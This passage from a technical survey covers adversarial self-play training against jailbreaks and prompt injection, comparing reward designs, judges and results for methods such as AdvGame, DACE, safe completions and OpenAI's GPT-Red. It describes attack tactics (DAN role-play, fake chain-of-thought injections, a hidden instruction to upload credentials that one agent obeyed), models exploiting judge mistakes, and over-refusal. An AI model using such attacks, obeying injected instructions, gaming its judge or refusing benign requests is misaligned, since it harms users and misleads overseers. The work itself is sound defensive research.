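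| Reward | Gibberish on a harmful seed | Gibberish on a benign seed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored quality score | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| Self-RedTeam and MAGIC | 0 for both | Defender earns full reward |
| AdvGRPO | Defender earns almost full reward | Defender earns little (no attacker takes part) |
| AdvGame | Neither gains | Neither gains |

In each round of AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of a seed and the defender answers each faithful version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, and DPO trains the defender to prefer it. The judge then compares the two winning answers to decide which version was the better attack. Using the winning answers trains the attacker against a slightly better defender than the current one.

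Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of this game has exactly one equilibrium, but they don't prove that the defender is safe at that equilibrium. The idealised defender also knows the original seed and whether it is harmful, while the real one has to infer both from the rewritten request.

### Results on both errors

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
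| Attack success, HarmBench's ready-made attacks | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.0% → 7.4% |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| Compliance, disguised benign requests | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Compliance, XSTest | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
| Answer quality, Arena-Hard | 55.5 → 61.3 | 33.6 → 41.0 |

DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules.

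For Qwen, the attack success rate fell by 61 points on WildJailbreak, while compliance with disguised benign requests fell by less than 6. The model also resisted attacks that adapted to it. PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, succeeded on 45.0% of HarmBench's behaviours against the original model, 37.2% against the Self-RedTeam version and 7.2% against the AdvGame version. AdvGame trained only on readable attacks, and GCG, which uses the model's weights to find strings that make it comply, succeeded about equally often against AdvGame (25.3%) and Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

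The Llama model refused almost a third of the disguised benign requests but answered more of XSTest's plain questions than before, so XSTest again failed to detect the over-refusal.

Paulus and colleagues blame the drop in compliance on a weaker attacker. Ordinary Llama refused to write attacks, so they used a copy without refusals. They think this copy found too few harmless prompts disguised as attacks, which are hard to write. They suggest adding varied benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, but left these out to study the game itself. MAGIC's results fit this explanation. Its attacker first learned from 20,000 benign requests that another model had rewritten to look adversarial, and its Llama defender kept a compliance rate of 96.8%. The two teams used different judges, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

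Other defences had similar trouble in the same tests. A publicly released Llama 3 8B model trained with circuit breakers answered 48.4% of the disguised benign requests, and one trained with latent adversarial training answered 68.0%. Both resisted DAN almost completely, unlike AdvGame's Llama model.

### How much of the gain comes from the swap?

In the tests by Paulus and colleagues, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 41.1% for Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for AdvGame's. This comparison doesn't isolate the swapped reward, because the methods differ in other important ways:

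- AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models, while Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles.
- AdvGame's judge for Qwen is a general model with 32 billion parameters that compares two replies. Self-RedTeam uses WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels one reply at a time.
- AdvGame learns from preferences through DPO, while Self-RedTeam uses reinforcement learning with numerical rewards.
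- Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four.

None of AdvGame's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, restores the mirrored reward. They do show how much some of the other choices matter. All of these runs used Qwen2.5-7B and kept the swap:

| Version | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Arena-Hard |
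|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learned only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

AdvGame generates its training text with a moving average of the models' recent weights instead of the newest weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Without the moving average, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam, despite the swapped reward. The swap is therefore not enough to produce AdvGame's result, and other choices have effects large enough to account for the whole gap between the two methods.

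The pairwise judge also mattered more than the learning attacker. With a judge that scored replies one at a time, training rewards looked better but benchmark results were worse. Paulus and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were exploiting the judge's mistakes, and they saw the same pattern with a smaller judge. The table has no figures for benign compliance, so it can't show how these choices affect over-refusal.

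Paulus and colleagues also trained a version with GRPO and numerical scores, which they consider the closest to Self-RedTeam, although it uses separate models, a different reward and a different judge.

| Model | Method | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, disguised benign | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame with GRPO | 22.3% | 93.6% | 85.2% |
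| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame with GRPO | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% |

Both GRPO models were harder to attack but refused more disguised benign requests, so at least part of the safety gain may come from greater caution. GRPO may also be able to produce better models than these. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO training unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable in every version of AdvGRPO they tested.

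Shared weights are another possible explanation for Self-RedTeam's weaker results. Wen and colleagues argue that the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measures this conflict as the cosine similarity between the attacker's and defender's updates, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed and 0 when they are unrelated. For a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity was about −0.008 over 500 episodes. A conflict this small, though statistically clear, is weak evidence that shared weights cause a large loss of safety, but it could build up over a long run.

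A mirrored reward is therefore a reasonable choice when the judge's labels give the attacker little credit for nonsense, as in MAGIC. With a graded quality score, the swap is safer, and it adds little work because the same judge can check for both compliance and deflection. To test the swap directly, a team could run AdvGame with one change, giving the attacker the opposite of the defender's preferences. The team should also count how many of the attacker's wins come from unreadable replies, since Paulus and colleagues argue that such wins will occur but give no figures.

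### Replacing the opponent with a partner

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, in which two models cooperate. A conversation agent answers the user. If a feedback agent judges the answer to be unsafe or an over-refusal, it gives advice and the conversation agent tries again.

The conversation agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer is neither harmful nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent is rewarded for how much its advice improves the answer, but only if it diagnosed the original answer correctly. For example, if it correctly identifies an over-refusal and its advice leads to a helpful answer, both agents receive a reward.

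The researchers trained both agents from Llama 3.1 8B. The table averages three tests of attack success and two of over-refusal:

| Version | Attack success | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Trained with the same reward, no feedback agent | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Most of the reduction in over-refusal came from training the conversation agent on a reward that counted both harmful answers and over-refusals. The feedback agent mainly reduced harmful answers further. It has to run alongside the conversation agent after release, but it intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

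WaltzRL has no attacker. It trained its agents on existing attacks from WildJailbreak and harmless requests from OR-Bench, so they never faced attacks designed to exploit their current weaknesses. A team could add an attacker to generate such attacks.

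## When refusing is not the only safe response

Many risky requests have a safe answer that is more useful than a refusal, and an agent that encounters a hostile instruction partway through a task fails its user if it simply stops. In both cases, the judge has to grade what the defender wrote or did, not just whether it refused, and this also changes what the attacker should be rewarded for. Most of the rewards discussed so far instead treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request, though AdvGame is a partial exception because it rewards deflections.

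### How safe completions work

OpenAI replaced refusal training with a method it calls safe completions when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the reason with two prompts about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both prompts asked for the same technical figures, but one sounded slightly more malicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse harmful requests, refused the more malicious-sounding prompt outright and answered the other in full, so anyone who wanted the figures only had to choose the milder wording. Given the milder prompt, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

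The model first learns to imitate three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully. On restricted topics it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely fulfil any part of a request, it declines politely, gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response with two reward models:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A response scores 1 for safety if it complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between if it is borderline. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers useful alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

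OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the response would make the harmful act materially easier. The prompt still matters, because the model should refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

### One request, two ways of scoring

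Suppose someone asks how thieves usually steal cars. Yuan and colleagues give this as an example of a question that the model may answer only with a broad overview. Here are four possible responses:

- a bare refusal
- a refusal with advice on protecting a car
- an overview, which explains that thieves take cars with the keys left inside, relay the signal from a keyless fob or tow the car away
- working instructions for stealing a particular model

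The table shows their scores under the two-term refusal reward from the earlier worked example and under the safe-completion reward. The helpfulness scores use the 1-to-4 scale from the paper's tests, rescaled to 0 to 1, so the numbers are only illustrative.

| Response | Two terms, request labelled harmful | Two terms, request labelled benign | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
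| Refusal with advice | 2 | 0 | 0.33 × 1 = 0.33 |
| Overview | 0 | 2 | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 |
| Working instructions | −2 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

If the judge labels the request harmful, the two-term reward gives the overview 2 points less than a bare refusal, so training discourages the best answer under the policy. An attacker with the mirrored reward would gain 2 points by turning a refusal into an overview, even though the overview teaches nobody anything dangerous. If the judge labels the request benign, the overview scores highest, but working instructions score the same as a refusal.

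The content-based score ranks the overview first without needing a label for the request. It also produces a tie, between a bare refusal and working instructions, which is why the credit for indirect helpfulness matters. If the defender assigns probability v to a full answer being a severe violation, a full answer earns 1 − v on average. When the alternative is an overview worth 0.67, a full answer scores higher on average only if v is below one third. (The match with the earlier one-third threshold is a coincidence.) When the best alternative is a refusal with advice, a full answer scores higher until v reaches two thirds. A defender that can give only bare refusals should answer in full unless it is certain of a violation. A reward model that undervalues good refusals would therefore lead the defender to answer in full even when a violation is likely.

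The product also doesn't strictly limit harm. A more detailed answer that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness would earn 0.8, more than the overview, despite a borderline violation. A team could prevent this by setting the reward to 0 whenever safety falls below a cutoff, but training would then put less pressure on the defender to keep its remaining violations mild.

Giving the attacker the negative of this reward would bring back the gibberish problem. Instead, an attacker looking for harm could earn 1 minus the safety score, and one looking for unhelpfulness could earn the help the policy allows minus the help the defender safely gave. In the car example, the second attacker would earn 0.67 for provoking a bare refusal and 0.33 for provoking a refusal with advice. Scoring it would require working out what the best permitted answer looks like, which is harder than spotting a refusal.

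### Safe completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones.

The cleanest comparison is between two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, though the paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart. Overall, the two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point out of four on malicious ones. Much of that larger gain could come from more informative refusals, because the scale gives a hard refusal 1 point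 and a reply that offers safety education 2.

The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which gave safe responses more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

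| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

These results make it less likely that the gains come from a quirk of the automated judge. In the controlled pair, the main benefit was greater helpfulness at about the same level of safety.

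Safe completions also seem to make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A judge that only labels responses safe or unsafe would miss this difference.

The one loss was on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the controlled model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later and more conservative method, keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing, and steers the model's responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

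None of these tests used an attacker trained against the model. Such an attacker can exploit partial answers by starting with a general discussion and pushing for more detail, or by collecting harmless-looking pieces over several messages. A judge that scores each reply separately could pass every piece and miss that they are harmful together.

### Agents that read hostile instructions

In a prompt injection, the user's request is usually legitimate and the hostile instruction comes from someone else. If an agent is summarising a user's email and one message contains an instruction to forward private files, the agent should ignore that instruction and finish the summary.

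An agent can also complete the user's task and still do what the attacker wants. In one test by OpenAI, a user asked how an item in Apple's accounts had changed over a year, and a search result contained a hidden instruction to upload credentials. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the upload command and then gave the user the correct figure. GPT-5.6 gave the same figure without running the command. A judge that saw only the final answers would have given both models the same score.

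The judge therefore has to check the attack and the task separately. OpenAI doesn't publish an exact formula for GPT-Red's rewards, but a simple version would look like this:

| What the agent does | Attacker | Defender, if only resisting counts | Defender, if resisting and finishing both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction, finishes the task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the instruction, abandons the task | 0 | 1 | 0 |
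| Obeys the instruction, finishes the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys the instruction, abandons the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent is scored only on resisting attacks, one that quits at the first suspicious sentence scores the same as one that resists and finishes its task. If finishing the task also counts, an agent that quits scores nothing. The attacker also scores nothing when the agent quits, so the game is not zero-sum.

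### What GPT-Red earns reward for

OpenAI built most of GPT-Red's training scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models, such as web research, coding and work with email. In a typical scenario, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as leaking a password, and may edit one piece of outside material that the defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The defender then continues its task from the point where it encounters the attack. GPT-Red gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules, and the defender's reward works roughly as in the last column above.

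The chat methods needed a separate way to penalize blanket refusal, such as the benign seeds in Self-RedTeam. Reusing existing tasks avoids this because every attack interrupts a legitimate task. The team can count finished tasks in the same runs it uses to measure resistance, without building a second dataset.

The goals that OpenAI lists for these attacks include stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files, so GPT-Red has little incentive to write text that only stops the agent from working, like the false warnings that Li and colleagues planted in documents. During training, the defender's reward discourages it from quitting when attacked, but it may never encounter an attack designed to make it quit.

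GPT-Red also trains on direct injections, in which a message in the conversation tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's rule about output format. The attacker can win by getting the defender to break any of those instructions, and OpenAI often gives the two opposite rewards. One attack asks for output so deeply nested that the defender is likely to make a mistake and break the required format. This attacks helpfulness because the output is harmless but the developer's software can't read it.

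For jailbreaks, the judge uses a rubric to score how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe completion, as appropriate. A safe overview should therefore score low, and a reply that includes some of the dangerous details should score higher than one that includes none.

The rubric measures only harm. A bare refusal is at least as far from the maximally harmful answer as a useful safe completion is, so the rubric alone gives the defender no extra reward for the more useful reply. That incentive has to come from the rest of the defender's training.

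### How robust GPT-5.6 became

GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's prompt injections. Its largest reported gain was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the defending model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because OpenAI had trained it to resist injections, but not with attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. Much else changed between the two models, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. A smaller controlled experiment gives more direct support: a defender trained against a learning attacker became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than defenders trained against fixed attackers.

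OpenAI also tested its models on scenarios it had kept out of training. GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in an internal copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. The test left out the safeguards that products add around the model, so a real attacker might do worse. However, GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks in other scenarios. OpenAI's results, with one grading error corrected, show that GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the original competition.

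For other, harder tests, OpenAI held back the strongest attacks, some datasets and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each test, but no more than 89%.

An outside benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, also found more weaknesses. It used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and an 8.5% chance for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, tested with safeguards on. These figures are compatible with the result below 4%, which is an average over single attempts in a different test. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the 15-attempt figure is closer to the risk that a developer faces.

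The gains didn't carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers adapt over several turns and a judge scores whether the reply meaningfully helps someone do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. We would expect this if robustness depends on the attacks used in training, since GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which had further robustness training, improved on both.

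### The missing over-refusal figures

GPT-5.6 could have become harder to attack by doing less. OpenAI acknowledges this in its announcement of GPT-Red, where it calls that kind of safety "not useful robustness". But neither the announcement nor the GPT-Red paper gives figures for the company's over-refusal tests, so readers can't check the claim that GPT-5.6 doesn't over-refuse or see how difficult the harmless requests in those tests were.

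The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give only partial evidence about over-refusal. The main content-safety benchmark in the GPT-5.6 card measures only the share of responses that don't violate policy, so it can't detect over-refusal. The card also describes new safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol that block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can cause friction for benign users, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. An over-refusal test run on the model alone would miss these blocks.

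In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats. The accompanying text gives no rates. The card's separate "safe completion rate" is based only on whether the model's response and actions break the safety policy, not on how helpful they are.

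OpenAI does publish a score that combines safety with task completion for a related risk, in which a coding agent accidentally overwrites a user's changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding this and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, so GPT-5.5 looks more careful. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. The tasks were difficult, so not all of the drop reflects excessive caution. Still, a similar pair of scores for prompt injection would show how often GPT-5.6 resists an attack and still finishes the user's work.

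## Keeping the attacks valid and varied

An attacker can earn a high reward under any of these objectives and still miss most of the defender's failures. It can change the seed's request, so that its successes are not the failures the team wanted to find. It can exploit the judge's mistakes. It can also repeat one tactic that works, so the defender learns to resist little else.

### Rewrites that change the request

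Self-RedTeam's attacker gains reward when its rewrite keeps the seed's label and loses the same amount when it doesn't. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone against a fixed defender, its attacks kept succeeding, but the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%.

The payoffs may explain why, if that attacker had the usual reward. Suppose a matching label earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B refused under 1% of disguised benign requests and answered 86% of disguised harmful ones. Against that defender, a faithful rewrite of a benign seed would earn the attacker about −1 on average, because the defender nearly always helps. Turning the seed into a harmful request would earn about 0.5. Faithful rewriting would earn more only if the faithfulness term were worth more than 1.7 points.

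On harmful seeds, the attacker has no such reason to change the intent. If all the unfaithful rewrites came from benign seeds, about 90% of the attacker's requests would be harmful, even though only half the seeds are. The defender would then earn nearly full reward by refusing everything.

A team can avoid tuning the penalty by making every unfaithful rewrite lose, whatever the defender replies, as AdvGame does. The label used in the defender's reward also matters. In DACE, the refusal term uses the seed's label, and the reward has no term for faithfulness, although the attacker is instructed to preserve the seed's intent. If the attacker turned a benign seed into a harmful request anyway, the defender would earn 0 whether it refused or gave a harmful answer.

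Checking that the labels match can also miss a change of subject. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone, it kept writing about disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed was about. If the seed was also harmful, the labels would still match. *CHASE* avoids this by checking the defender's answer against the original request.

Some attacks keep the right intent but are still invalid. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. When GPT-Red replaces an image that an agent needs, the new image must keep the facts required for the user's task. Otherwise the agent could fail because those facts were missing.

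### Mistakes in the judge

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers found in a search in June 2025. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. Sixty-six of the papers reported attack success rates, but only three measured utility, so most could not have detected a defender that had stopped being useful.

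The researchers then gave the same responses to eight judges. One researcher also labelled 1,040 responses by hand, all from attacks that add an optimised string to the request. By the human labels, the attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 5.0% against Llama 3 8B. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them failed attacks. The judges split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that the human had identified. High overall agreement can therefore hide frequent disagreement about successful attacks, which matter most for training the attacker.

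The judges also made different kinds of mistake:

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other responses counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 |

The moderation tool was given only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. An attacker trained with this tool as the judge could earn reward by asking about bombs and getting refused. With phrase-matching as the judge, it could earn reward when the response was an obvious joke, because a joke contains no apology.

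The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 under HarmBench's classifier (4.4% to 1.9%), but less vulnerable under the moderation tool (3.5% to 7.7%). Only the difference under the moderation tool was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the human labels showed no clear difference. The human labels came from one person and one set of requests, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not the truth.

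Wan and colleagues didn't train an attacker or defender against any of these judges. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that a model trained with a judge doesn't necessarily learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B with WildGuard as the judge and another with Qwen3Guard, then scored both with WildGuard. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 48.9% for the version trained with WildGuard and 44.1% for the one trained with Qwen3Guard. If the first version had improved mainly by exploiting WildGuard's mistakes, it should have had the lower rate. The two judges could still make some of the same mistakes.

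### ARES repairs the reward model too

A defender trained with a flawed reward model can learn to give harmful answers. *ARES* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) therefore attacks the defender and its reward model together. The attacker is a language model that doesn't refuse requests. It combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request, then writes a harmful answer and a safe one. A separate filter discards requests that aren't harmful.

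The defender answers the request and a judge scores its answer, while the reward model scores the prepared answers. The result determines what needs repair:

| Defender's answer | Reward model | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores a harmful answer highly | Reward model |
| Harmful | Scores the harmful answer low | Defender |
| Harmful | Scores the harmful answer highly | Both |

The reward model is trained first, so that it prefers the safe answers before it provides the reward for training the defender. If the defender were trained first, the faulty reward model would still reward some of the harmful answers that the training was meant to remove.

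Liang and colleagues tested this on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The full method raised the share of fully safe answers on HarmBench from 75% to 95%. Repairing only the defender raised the share to 86% after training on 3,000 successful attacks. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 samples, so the amount of data doesn't explain its advantage.

Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose from 7% to 10%. Without FalseReject, a dataset meant to reduce over-refusal, the rate was 19%. ARES looks only for harmful answers that the reward model scores highly. A team with a combined objective could also look for harmless requests on which the reward model scores a refusal above a helpful answer.

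In the first round, 63.5% of attacks exposed a weakness, compared with 4.3% after the repairs. The second figure is weak evidence about attacks that ARES doesn't cover, such as multi-turn conversations and optimised strings.

Three security researchers checked the judge on 100 responses from the first round. They agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. That supports using the judge to find weaknesses in the original model, but it doesn't show how well the judge works on the subtler failures left after training.

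### How attackers settle on a few tactics

An attacker that finds a good tactic early has little incentive to try another. To measure the variety of attacks, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort them into 35 tactics taken from *WildTeaming at Scale*. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks when the attacker was trained alone, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play.

They also calculated an effective number of tactics, which is lower when a few tactics dominate. It was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 under self-play. A defender that keeps learning makes a repeated tactic less effective, which pushes the attacker to find another. Still, 4.6 out of 35 is low, and self-play without private reasoning produced the attacks that were least varied in wording and meaning.

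In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tactics, even in self-play. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to particular kinds of attack. A tactic that beats one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker does better if it uses its test drafts to look for each defender's weakness.

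In one experiment, an early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. OpenAI then replayed the attacks found for each defender against the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them. OpenAI doesn't report how many tactics the attacker finds when it trains against one defender compared with several, so it is unclear how much the extra defenders help. A team without nine suitable models could try saved copies of its own defender from different points in training, though these may share many weaknesses.

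*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) finds that, with a fixed computing budget, getting more successful attacks tends to make them less varied or less like real users' requests.

### DACE, step by step

DACE, which builds on Wen and colleagues' method MAGIC, rewards variety directly and keeps old attacks in the defender's training. Yu and colleagues divide attacks into 120 types by combining 12 categories of harm with 10 styles, such as role-play or technical language.

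1. Before the game, the attacker imitates about 40,000 examples, half from harmful seeds and half from benign ones. It learns to reason, name an attack type and then write the request.
2. In each of ten rounds, the attacker trains first, while the defender stays fixed. It rewrites each seed four times and earns the negative of the defender's two-part reward, along with a bonus for under-used attack types and a smaller term for correct formatting.
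3. Successful attacks, from harmful and benign seeds alike, go into an archive.
4. The defender then trains while the attacker stays fixed. Each batch has 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive.

The bonus depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the archive covers the attack types:

bonus = increase in entropy from this attack ÷ largest increase any one attack could give

A negative result becomes 0. Suppose there were only three types, with 6, 3 and 1 attacks in the archive. Another attack of the rarest type would earn the full bonus of 1, one of the middle type 0.19, and one of the most common type nothing. Rewording a familiar attack doesn't raise the bonus. The division keeps the bonus useful late in training, when one more attack barely changes the entropy of a large archive. An unsuccessful attack earns half the bonus, which still gives the attacker some incentive to explore.

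The attacker labels its own attack type, so it could falsely label an attack as a rare type to get the bonus. Yu and colleagues checked 4,000 rewrites at each of three points in training with a separate classifier, whose labels matched the attacker's on 94–96% of them. The match rate did not decline steadily, which it would have done if the attacker were learning to mislabel its attacks.

For each archived attack, DACE counts successes, s, and failures, f, and estimates the chance that it still works:

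estimated threat = (1 + s) ÷ (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success and an estimated threat of two thirds. DACE chooses which attacks to replay by drawing a random value for each one from the plausible range of its threat and taking the 32 highest. This favours attacks that keep working but also gives less-tested ones a chance. All counts shrink by 10% each round because old results are a weaker guide to a defender that has since changed. DACE removes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and is based on enough results.

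The published procedure counts a replay as a success if any answer was unsafe. Taken literally, this rule would treat a harmless request that still provokes refusals as a failed attack, and DACE would eventually drop it. A team reusing the method should also count refusals of harmless requests as successes.

### How DACE compares with MAGIC

| Model | Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, disguised benign | Compliance, XSTest |
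|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| | DACE | 6.8% | 99.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 58.3% | 100% | 93.6% |
| | MAGIC | 7.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| | DACE | 7.5% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 65.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| | MAGIC | 14.7% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| | DACE | 11.8% | 96.0% | 89.4% |

DACE made Qwen2.5-7B harder to attack than MAGIC did, with less over-refusal on disguised requests. For Qwen2.5-14B, attack success was almost the same, but the model complied with more benign requests. For Llama, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but XSTest compliance fell from the original model's 90.8% to 89.4%, a difference of three or four questions.

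The original and MAGIC figures come from the MAGIC paper. Yu and colleagues re-ran MAGIC twice on Qwen2.5-7B, and the average of the two runs was within 0.8 points of the published figure on every measure. The Llama comparison is less reliable because it seems to mix two judges. The quoted Llama figures almost exactly match results that the DACE paper elsewhere attributes to WildGuard, while Qwen3Guard seems to have scored the DACE version. When WildGuard scored all three versions, XSTest compliance was 90.8% for the original, 93.1% for MAGIC and 93.6% for DACE, so the apparent drop may come from the change of judge.

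The judge matters even more for attack success, because Qwen3Guard also supplied DACE's training reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak under three judges:

| Judge | Original | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are no longer near zero when the judge changes, and emphasise that DACE still ranks ahead of MAGIC. It does here, but its lead under GPT-4o is only half a point.

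The evidence for DACE is stronger on attacks that adapt to the defender. With GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR succeeded on 17.8% of HarmBench's requests against DACE's Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 25.3% against MAGIC's. For Llama, the rates were 7.2% with DACE and 20.9% with MAGIC.

### Narrowing and forgetting are separate problems

Yu and colleagues also removed the bonus and the replay one at a time. The last column of the table below shows how often attacks archived about a third of the way through training still worked against the final defender. Each row is a single run on Qwen2.5-7B.

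| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest | Attack types in the archive | Success of old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.8% | 94.0% | 100% | 7.3% |
| No bonus | 15.0% | 92.4% | 34.7% | 9.4% |
| No replay | 16.0% | 90.0% | 99.1% | 24.5% |

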